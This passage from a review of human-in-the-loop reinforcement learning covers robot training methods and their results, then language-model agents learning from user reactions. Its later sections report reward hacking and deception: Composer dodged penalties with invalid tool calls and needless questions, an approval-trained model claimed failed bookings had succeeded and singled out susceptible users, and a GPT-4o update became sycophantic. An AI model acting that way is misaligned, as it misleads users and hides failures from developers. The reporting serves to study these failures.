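| Fit its top panel | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
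| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower* | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan* | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

\* The imitation baseline was behavioural cloning from 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for flipping.

The robot also assembled the whole shelf in all ten attempts by running the three panel policies in sequence, with up to two tries at each part. The imitation policies succeeded in one of ten attempts.

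These are very strong results for a few hours of training per task, but 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would matter on a production line. Luo and colleagues report an average of 49.7 per cent for HG-DAgger, but this includes the two tasks that used plain behavioural cloning. Without those, the average is about 54 per cent.

HIL-SERL also had an advantage in this comparison because HG-DAgger had no access to the success classifier. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of a task reward and reinforcement learning. That benefit is well worth the few minutes spent collecting examples of success, at least when camera images show whether the task is complete.

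A further test with the memory card, the dashboard and the pan shows how much the takeovers contributed. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded in all of the pan attempts, 48 per cent of the memory card attempts and none of the dashboard attempts, so live correction was essential for the dashboard but not for the pan. The Jenga policy was also trained without takeovers, because nobody could usefully correct the whipping motion while it was under way.

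HIL-SERL has since become a standard comparison for newer methods. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real-robot tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations for each.

### Why a task reward can take the agent beyond its trainer

An imitation policy improves by matching the trainer more closely. It may average out some of the trainer's random errors, but it has no way to find a movement that works better. If the trainer moves slowly because the hand controller is awkward, the policy learns to move slowly.

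A discounted task reward encourages the agent to find faster routes, even if no trainer has demonstrated one. The memory card policy used a discount factor of 0.97 and made ten decisions a second. From the start of an attempt, a success after 8.3 seconds is therefore worth 0.97⁸³, or about 0.08, while a success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23, nearly three times as much.

The agent can also learn which of the trainer's movements helped, because a clumsy movement in the buffer gets a low value if it leads to slower or fewer successes. Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with DAPG, a reinforcement learning method that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, DAPG succeeded in only 8 per cent of attempts at the memory card task and 18 per cent of attempts at the dashboard task.

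Practice also teaches the agent to recover from its own errors. When the experimenters forced the gripper open during a task, the HIL-SERL policies picked the object up again and continued. Luo and colleagues attribute this recovery to exploration during training. They showed it on video but did not measure how often it worked.

The paper also calls the run times "super-human", but its published table compares the robot with imitation policies, not with people timed at the same task. The figures are good evidence that the robot became faster than policies that copied its trainer, but little evidence of how it compares with someone who plugs in a memory card by hand.

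The advantage over imitation disappears in several circumstances:

- *The agent never succeeds.* A reward that arrives only at the end has no effect if the agent never reaches the end, as in the dashboard task without takeovers.
- *The reward is wrong.* The classifier checks every step, so even rare errors add up. If it mistook one failed image in 1,000 for a success and its errors were independent, about one in ten failed attempts of 100 steps would earn the reward. The agent could then learn to produce the images that fool the classifier. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples when they found such errors.
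- *The trainer is already excellent.* In RLIF's Walker task with the best trainer, a version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113, slightly above RLIF's 109.
- *The task is too long.* Luo and colleagues don't know whether HIL-SERL would work for much longer tasks, which need more practice. They also did not test it in cluttered, changing surroundings.

### Updating live or between rounds

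HIL-SERL updates the policy while the robot is working. HG-DAgger retrains it after each round of takeovers. RLIF's robot experiments also used rounds, six for the peg task and seven for the cloth task. EIL can work either way, but Spencer and colleagues updated it in batches to make their experiments easier to repeat.

With live updates, the trainer can soon see whether a correction has worked and doesn't have to keep repeating it. But the policy may change in the middle of a test, before anyone has checked the new version. Training in rounds allows time for these checks and for slower computation. Six rounds in 20 minutes still fit into one session, so the trainer can adjust to the robot's progress along the way. A trainer whose robot gets a new policy overnight can't adjust in the same way.

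### Adapting large pretrained robot models

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task, with only the image network pretrained. A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that has already learned from many recordings of robots to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Takeovers can help adapt such a model to a particular job.

ConRFT combines behavioural cloning with Q-learning, according to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026). Cloning trains the model to imitate actions that people have taken, while Q-learning trains it to favour actions with higher estimated values. Cloning is most useful at the start, when those estimates are still poor and could lead the model to abandon skills it already has. *Semantics-to-Contact* also describes HAPO, which uses takeovers to steer such models away from unwanted movements. The paper criticises both methods for applying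 reinforcement learning to the entire task, when dividing the task into stages could leave less to learn.

RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in 2025, trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and trainers' corrections. A learned value function estimates the advantage of each recorded action, and this estimate determines whether the action is labeled better or worse than usual. Trainers' corrections are always labeled better. The model learns to generate actions that match a given label, and when the robot is working, the program gives the model the "better" label. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts without copying them. RECAP trains in rounds, so a correction affects the next version of the model, not the attempt the trainer is watching.

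## How much human effort do interventions take, and can it be reduced?

Robot studies usually report a trainer's effort as an intervention rate, the share of steps that the trainer controls. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, measured an average rate of 34.3 per cent for HIL-SERL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured 47.1 per cent for the same method, and *UniIntervene++*, the October successor to *UniIntervene*, reports 54.0 per cent. The tasks differed and the trainers probably did too, so a method's rate is meaningful only when compared with other rates from the same study.

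The intervention rate also leaves out the time a trainer spends watching. Training one task with HIL-SERL took Liu and colleagues 80.7 minutes on average. Multiplying each task's time by its intervention rate gives about 40 minutes of steering, and someone had to watch the robot for the other 40. Liu and colleagues' own method, PACT, cut steering time by about 40 per cent, to about 24 minutes, but the trainer's total time, including watching, fell by only 22 per cent, to 63 minutes.

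None of the three papers states how many people did the steering, or whether the researchers did it themselves. If one practised person supervised every run, a newcomer might need far more time.

### Taking over when progress stalls

Deng and colleagues argue that most takeovers rescue robots that are in no danger but have stopped making progress. They added a program to HIL-SERL that detects such stalls and steers the robot out of them, leaving the trainer to deal with unsafe or unfamiliar situations. It works as follows:

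1. Before the session, a model learns from recorded attempts to estimate progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels rise evenly from 0 to 1 in successful attempts and stay at 0 in failed ones.
2. During the session, a vision-language model predicts what the robot's next action will lead to and how much that outcome is worth.
3. The program compares the last eight changes in V with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

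   risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − change in V i steps ago)

It takes over when its prediction of this risk reaches zero.
4. It searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries from the same task for the most similar situation. The better state the robot reached in that recovery becomes the goal.
5. A recovery policy steers the robot towards the goal for eight steps, which also go into the replay buffer.

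Suppose V has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps. The weighted shortfalls add up to about 0.028, so the risk is about 0.02 and the program takes over. If V had instead risen by 0.01 at every step except for a drop of 0.02 two steps ago, the sum would be about −0.004 and the robot would carry on. A brief setback, such as loosening the grip to grasp an object better, therefore need not trigger a takeover.

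| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: human control | With UniIntervene: success | With UniIntervene: human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out an eggplant | 90% | 28.7% | 95% | 10.0% |
| Insert a tube | 60% | 30.2% | 70% | 15.8% |
| Insert a memory module | 85% | 32.3% | 95% | 12.1% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85% | 30.5% | 90% | 10.9% |
| Fold a towel | 85% | 49.8% | 90% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 34.3% | 88% | 14.6% |

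The paper's "8.6%" gain in success is relative. The success rate increased by 7 percentage points, from 81% to 88%. With 20 test attempts per task, that is seven more successes in 100, which could easily be chance. The drop in human control is more convincing because it is large on every task and covers three training runs.

A competing program that took over when it predicted a failure reduced human control to 24.6 per cent, but success fell to 77 per cent. Deng and colleagues explain that some failures are hard to see. For example, a memory module that is almost in place looks much like one fully in place, whereas a stall shows up over several steps.

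The 14.6 per cent covers only the training sessions. UniIntervene also needs recordings of successes, failures and recoveries for each task, and the study doesn't count the effort of collecting them.

### Learning when to hand back control

UniIntervene's program learns everything before the session, so it cannot adapt as the robot improves. In *UniIntervene++*, a scheduler learns during the session which of three controllers should act:

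- the robot's own policy
- a correction that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, which carries out a task plan made up of movement and gripper commands, using estimates of where the objects are.

The scheduler receives the task reward minus a penalty for each use of either form of help. At times, the system makes the robot work without help. These periods get longer after repeated good results and shorter if the robot strays too far from the demonstrated path. A person takes over only for safety.

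The comparison included AutoSERL, another system that automates corrections. Each success rate comes from 300 test attempts:

| Method | Average success | Average human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Here UniIntervene has no advantage over HIL-SERL in success, which makes it more likely that the 7-point gain in June was partly luck. UniIntervene's intervention rates for tube insertion and whiteboard wiping, 15.8 and 10.9 per cent, are identical in the June and October papers, while HIL-SERL's rate for wiping rose from 30.5 to 63.1 per cent. The October paper may have reused the June measurements for UniIntervene, in which case its comparison of intervention rates is not entirely fair.

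UniIntervene++'s longest training run, on moving a ring, took 131 minutes. The run's intervention rate of 0.3 per cent corresponds to about 24 seconds of human steering, though someone had to be ready to take over throughout. A program also corrected the robot, and averaged over the five tasks, either the program or a person was correcting it during 56 per cent of training steps. On the ring task, the robot's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

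Much of the help came from CodePolicy. Without it, and with no human corrections, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks the researchers tested. Without the path correction, it succeeded about half the time. Some of the human effort has moved from steering the robot to preparation, because CodePolicy needs a workable plan for each task and reliable estimates of object positions. The paper doesn't report how much work these took to prepare.

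### When the trainer's timing varies

The timing of human corrections can mislead the learner. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. The operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, the timing of more than half the interventions varied by over a third of a second. For one of them, the timing of 13 per cent varied by more than 3.3 seconds.

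In the socket example, where the arm makes ten movements a second, 3.3 seconds is 33 steps, more than twice the length of the drift. RLIF, which penalises the step before a takeover, could therefore punish the drift in one attempt and a harmless movement in the next. However, the operators were only marking videos, so their timing may differ at the controls. The test also measured only how inconsistent their timing was, not how late they were, because nobody knows the right moment to step in.

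RLIF's learner estimates only the average return of each action. GAINS estimates the spread of possible returns and discards the most optimistic estimates when it updates. It chooses an action by sampling several candidates and comparing their worse outcomes. Suppose action A always returns 6, while action B returns 10 two thirds of the time and the trainer steps in the other third, which makes the return −1. B has the higher average, 6.3, but the worse half of its returns averages only 2.7, so GAINS chooses A.

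In simulation, GAINS arranged boxes successfully in 94 per cent of trials. The paper reports this as 44 per cent above RLIF, apparently meaning percentage points. On real robots, GAINS reached over 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug.

It is less clear that these gains come from handling inconsistent timing. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cautious choice of actions, success on the box task fell by 13.4 per cent and the robot broke safety limits 28 more times during training. Success fell further, by 30.7 per cent, when they removed an adjustment that lets the learner respond fully to the large reward for success. That adjustment would help even with a perfectly consistent trainer. The study did not compare consistent and inconsistent trainers.

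In the simulated tests, people decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrections. The researchers had used GAINS itself to train the programs for the box task and a rope task, the two tasks where GAINS had its clearest lead.

### When a rescue looks like the robot's own success

A rescue can also lead the learner to overvalue the mistakes that came before it. The HIL-SERL paper warned of this effect when long takeovers repeatedly end in success. In the socket example, the trainer always saves the attempt after the robot drifts left, so the learner may overvalue the drift and the policy may then drift more readily.

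Liu and colleagues designed PACT to correct this:

1. A model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate progress from camera images and the arm's position.
2. After an attempt with a takeover, the program looks for a drop in estimated progress of more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks the stretch from that point until progress resumes or the trainer takes over.
3. It compares the value estimates of the trainer's first action and of the action the robot would have taken instead. If the robot's action has the higher value, the difference is an error, because the trainer evidently preferred the other action.
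4. It subtracts this error from the learning targets in the marked stretch, in full at the end and only 5 per cent of it at the start.
5. It also moves the policy directly towards the trainer's action and away from the robot's.

If the learner values pressing down at 0.5 and the trainer's correction, lifting, at 0.4, the error is 0.1. The program lowers the target by 0.1 for the last marked step, by about 0.02 for a step halfway through and by 0.005 for the first. It penalises the early steps less because they may have been reasonable.

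Across five real tasks, PACT averaged 82.5 per cent success, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and its intervention rate was 32.3 per cent, compared with 47.1. The paper reports the gain in success as "24.5%", which here means percentage points. Much of that gain came from the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. The average gain on the other four tasks was 17.5 points. The paper doesn't give the number of test attempts.

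On one insertion task, PACT did worse when either of its two kinds of correction was removed. After 30 minutes, the full method succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the corrected value targets and 80 per cent without the direct push towards the trainer's actions. Removing that push also raised the intervention rate from 32.5 to 45 per cent.

PACT lowered the inflated values, but it may have lowered them too far. In the marked stretches, HIL-SERL's estimates exceeded the returns from the recorded attempts by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the task. PACT's estimates fell below those returns by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger on four of the five tasks. However, the recorded returns include the trainer's rescue, so PACT's lower estimates may be closer to the returns a robot would get working alone.

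### Getting more from each correction

Trainers might also have to intervene less if the robot learned more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* does this with a separate model that learns mainly from successful human experience, proposes a reference action in each state, and estimates that action's value. Training raises the robot's own estimate for the action if it is lower than the model's, but leaves it alone if it is higher, because the robot may have found a better way to continue.

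ReF-HIL also learns a "fence" around the actions that resemble human ones. Inside the fence, the policy can move towards any higher-value action without a penalty for differing from the trainer. Outside it, training pulls the policy back towards the reference action. In a test on routing two cables, the researchers added an imitation penalty inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the penalty and 90 per cent without it, though each version was trained only once.

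On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished at 91.7 to 100 per cent. The published error margins describe the spread over three batches of 20 tests, not repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much luck in training matters. In the same study, HIL-SERL scored only 0 to 16.7 per cent, though its developers had reported 100 per cent on all their own tasks. The ReF-HIL team ran their own adaptation of the published HIL-SERL code. The gap between the ReF-HIL and HIL-SERL scores is too large for the difference between the methods alone to explain.

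The value reference contributed most on the cable task, where success fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent without it. Removing the fence lowered success on the same task by 18.3 percentage points. On a gear assembly task, however, the robot did slightly better without the fence and finished in about half the time. When human corrections are clumsy, the fence can keep the robot from finding better movements.

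Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, leave the robot's original policy unchanged and train only a correction to it:

action = original policy's action + learned correction

The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with everything it learned from demonstrations. If the original policy would move 4 millimetres left and the trainer moves 1 millimetre right, the target correction is 5 millimetres right. The steps before a takeover also receive a penalty, which is largest for the last step.

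Iavorskaia and colleagues tested each trained policy from 50 starting positions and repeated each training run three times. They report that after ten minutes of training, Res-HIL outperformed HIL-SERL on all five tasks. It also did better than a similar correction method that used no human help, and better than imitation policies that had five times as many demonstrations.

That last comparison is more informative about the robot's performance than about human time saved. Collecting 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, so the extra 80 demonstrations took roughly 24 to 48 minutes. Res-HIL's training sessions lasted 20 or 45 minutes, with a trainer standing by.

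Neither paper compares ReF-HIL with Res-HIL. Res-HIL should work best when the original policy already performs most of the task correctly, because training discourages large corrections. If the original policy takes the wrong approach altogether, ReF-HIL can more easily replace that approach, as long as the trainer has shown a better one.

### Replacing the live trainer

AutoSERL (July 2026) aims to remove the need for live human corrections. According to *UniIntervene++*, it uses one successful demonstration to guide exploration and to bring the robot back from failure regions that its designers defined in advance. In that paper's tests, the automatic corrections alone produced no new successes to learn from on some tasks, so a person also had to intervene. The person controlled 0.1 per cent of steps in tube insertion but 33.6 per cent in towel folding. AutoSERL's average success rate was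 10 points below HIL-SERL's. A competing team ran these tests, and AutoSERL may do better on tasks its designers chose.

In one failure with AutoSERL, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the arm finished the movement with nothing in its grip. A live trainer would have seen the empty gripper and tried again. UniIntervene++ did try again, because its task plan included reopening the gripper.

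A trainer can also intervene when the robot is completing the task in the wrong way. In one of Res-HIL's tasks, the robot must fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. Pushing it straight in also works but could damage the parts, so the researchers count it as a failure. A trainer can stop the robot the first time it tries this. A program that monitors progress would count the lid going in as progress and not intervene, unless its training recordings included such attempts labelled as failures.

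## Can a deployed language-model agent learn from its users' reactions?

A user reacts to an agent only when it helps or hinders their work, whereas a trainer watches the agent in order to improve it. A programmer who deletes a suggested line or types "no, the other file" isn't trying to grade the model, so the developer has to decide what the reaction means.

Updates also take longer, often hours, because the developer first has to collect reactions from many users. Each user contributes very little and has no reason to be consistent or to praise good work. But the developer sees how the model does on real tasks, at a scale no team of trainers could match.

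### A reward for each suggestion

Cursor's Tab model shows the idea in its simplest form. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer either accepts a suggestion with a keystroke or doesn't. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

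0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises the reward withholds any suggestion with a lower chance of success. The update has the same form as COACH's but uses the programmer's keystroke instead of the trainer's score.

Jain reports that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much useful help as before with fewer interruptions.

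### Cursor's five-hour loop for Composer

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Much of its training takes place without users: the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Jackson and colleagues argue that a simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer well but not the programmer. In March 2026 they described a loop that learns from real sessions:

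1. Cursor serves the current version of the model, called a *checkpoint*, to its users.
2. The editor records how people respond to the model's work.
3. A data pipeline turns these responses into rewards.
4. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through automated tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. One of them, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineers.
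6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The five-hour cycle works because most interactions are short and users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as the model takes on longer background jobs, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

They tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one:

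| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and in the post it doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. It also doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10 per cent of responses drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would bring the rate to about 9.7 per cent, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to about 6.9 per cent.

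The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so the improvement is good evidence that the training worked as Cursor intended, but weaker evidence that the code got better. Counting the bugs found in the code a month later would be a more independent check.

### Two ways Composer avoided a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues also disclosed two failures. The first involved *tool calls*, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for failing.

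A discarded example can't directly reinforce the behaviour in it, but that behaviour can still become more likely if training makes the alternatives less likely. Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 30 per cent of the time. The average reward for a genuine attempt is then −0.4, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a broken tool call becomes more likely even though it receives no reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

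The second failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Some of these questions are useful, since a vague request can lead to a bad edit. Tab's reward removes the incentive to hold back once a suggestion is likely enough to succeed, but a quirk in Composer's reward formula meant that this incentive never disappeared, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and modified the reward until the behaviour stabilised. The post doesn't describe the modification.

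Jackson and colleagues think live training makes such exploits more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users who need working code will complain. This argument is reasonable for problems a programmer can see, such as broken tool calls and needless questions. It is much weaker when the user can't see the problem or likes it.

### OpenClaw-RL: learning from what the user writes

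A reward reduces a user's reaction to one number. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the number shows that the response was bad but leaves out the instruction. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use both the reward and the instruction. Their system works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The research comes from Princeton University and has no direct connection to OpenClaw's core team, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

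A server runs the language model, and the assistant on the user's computer sends requests to it. When the user's next message arrives, a second model, the *judge*, reads it as a reaction to the previous response and votes +1, −1 or 0. "That worked" gets +1, and asking for the same thing again gets −1. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also rewrites the correction as a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a vote but no hint.

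The server answers the next request while the judge assesses earlier responses and a separate program updates the weights, so the user never has to wait for training. In the experiments with personal assistants, an update started after every 16 samples.

Language-model training often compares several answers to the same request, but a live user sees only one. The user's vote therefore serves directly as the advantage, as a trainer's score does in COACH. The vote applies to the whole response, so a −1 vote makes the good sentences less likely along with the bad ones.

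The hint gives more precise guidance. The program adds it to the original request and checks how the model's probabilities for each token would have changed. For each of the four tokens the model considered most likely at a given point, it calculates

gap = log P(token, with the hint) − log P(token, without the hint)

It limits the gap to between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by the token's share of the four tokens' total probability to get the token's advantage.

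Suppose a user complains that an answer has too much formatting, and the resulting hint is to use plain prose. At one point in the answer, the model's four most likely tokens are a mark that starts bold text (probability 0.5), an ordinary word (0.2) and two others (0.1 each). With the hint, the bold mark drops to 0.1 and the ordinary word rises to 0.5. The bold mark's gap in log probability is −1.61, which the limit cuts to −1. Its share of the four tokens' original probability is 0.5 / 0.9, so its advantage is −0.56. The ordinary word's advantage is 0.92 × 0.22, or about +0.20. The model learns to avoid the bold mark at that point without a penalty for the rest of the answer.

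A poor hint can do damage by pushing the model towards text it would never normally write. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the program picks the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens least. In a test with a larger model, the system learned users' preferences in about 12.5 sessions when hints were picked this way. With randomly chosen hints it took 16.1 sessions, slightly longer than with votes alone (15.8).

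Cursor used a similar technique in training Composer 2.5. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, the program inserted a reminder of the available tools and adjusted the model for that turn only. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls would have had almost no effect on the final reward.

### Simulated users with simple tastes

OpenClaw-RL's experiments used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to simulate three users working on school maths problems. The student wanted homework without signs of AI such as bold text and numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted marking comments of at least 100 tokens. The teacher wanted friendly feedback with phrases such as "well done!".

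The opening message of a session never mentioned these preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the assistant's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. They compared their system with Mem0 and Cognee, which leave the model unchanged and store information from past conversations for later use. The table shows averages across the three users, from five runs:

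| | Votes and hints | Votes only | Hints only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model shared by all three users | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints together clearly worked better than either alone. But with a separate model for each user, the full system was no faster than the memory systems, which need no training. For one person with one preference, keeping notes seems just as good, although the notes take up space in every later request.

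The advantage appeared only when the users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that progress on one of the three goals helps with the others because the goals are related. A shared model also learns from three people's sessions at once, which may explain part of the gain. One user did homework, one marked it and one wrote comments, so they never disagreed about the same task, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if two students wanted opposite styles.

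Real users' replies are also less tidy than those of a simulated user with a fixed rule, but there is some evidence that they are still useful. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of recorded conversations. They report better results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, with no loss of other abilities. However, the users in these recordings were not reacting to the model as it changed.

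### Approval is not the same as benefit

The main objection to all these systems is that a user may approve of a response that is bad for them. They may enjoy flattery, ignore long-term harm or believe a false claim.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training does in such cases. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model at the time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

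In another setting, users talked about harmful desires, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging those desires. When Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible to such encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose sensible advice pleases 98 users in 100 and encouragement pleases the other two. A model earns 98 approvals by giving everyone sensible advice, 2 by encouraging everyone, and 100 by telling the two groups apart and giving each what it likes. Training for approval therefore favours targeting, but the average rises by only two points, so a company that looks only at averages could easily miss the harm. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also failed to detect the harm,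 with scores no different from those before training.

The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users responded.

The same problem appears in a milder form with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would mark a response with a heart. Users did this for about one message in 1,000, often to end a conversation warmly. In a live test, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28 per cent more of them, or about 1.3 per 1,000 at that base rate. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and when training gave hearts too much weight, the model repeated farewells such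 as "Bye! Sending Love!". The prediction also tended to penalise justified refusals, because people rarely give refusals a heart.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

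The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings were therefore probably a cause, but not the only one, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

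The checks before release also relied partly on user approval. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

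OpenAI finished rolling out the update, an ordinary model release, on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. A loop like Cursor's, with a release every five hours, could have put out nine or ten more versions in those two days, each trained on reactions to the one before.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

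Giving users' approval less weight reduces the harm to a model's other qualities but doesn't eliminate it. Han and colleagues also tested a version that gave hearts a third as much weight as the stronger version did. It received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline and lost little helpfulness, but its safety score fell about as much as the stronger version's.

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

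They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

A more cautious approach is to keep users' reactions out of the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, because users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried models that predicted five kinds of reaction, but used only the two that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and these helped to select training examples. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such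 signals well in reinforcement learning.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. This shows that a company can improve a product without rewarding the model directly for users' reactions. But engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, so it can't show whether they are better off.

OpenAI promised to change how it decides whether to release a model. It said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results are good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. These steps address what went wrong in April 2025, but both posts were published within days of the withdrawal, too early to show whether the steps worked. Human testing would also be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle,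 because OpenAI's experts spend significant time with each new model. The check that Jackson and colleagues describe between Composer versions is a set of automated tests.

### Consent and privacy

A trainer knows that every score will change the agent, but users may not realise that their ordinary work changes it too. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that if a user turns off Privacy Mode, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. It doesn't train on customer data when the mode is on. Composer's loop therefore learns only from people who have the mode off, and companies with confidential code are probably under-represented among them.

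Training on personal conversations also creates privacy risks. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained for one person may absorb private information as well as preferences, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. A shared model could also expose one user's information to another. Information learned through training is harder to delete than a note in a memory system, because it is spread across the model's weights rather than stored in a single entry.

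Users can also mislead the model deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe false corrections and malicious instructions as an unsolved problem for live updates and call for stronger filtering of the training data. One person's reactions are a tiny part of each batch in a loop like Cursor's. A personal assistant that updates after 16 samples is much less protected, because a single hostile conversation could supply most of them.

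## How does it differ from offline preference learning?

Live scoring and offline preference learning usually differ in both the form and the timing of the judgement. A live trainer scores or corrects single pieces of behaviour, while an offline dataset holds pairwise comparisons collected beforehand.

Labels on single actions and comparisons can each be collected offline or during training. Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man volunteers labelled single actions offline. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons and kept collecting them while the agent trained.

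### Comparisons collected during training

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes side by side:

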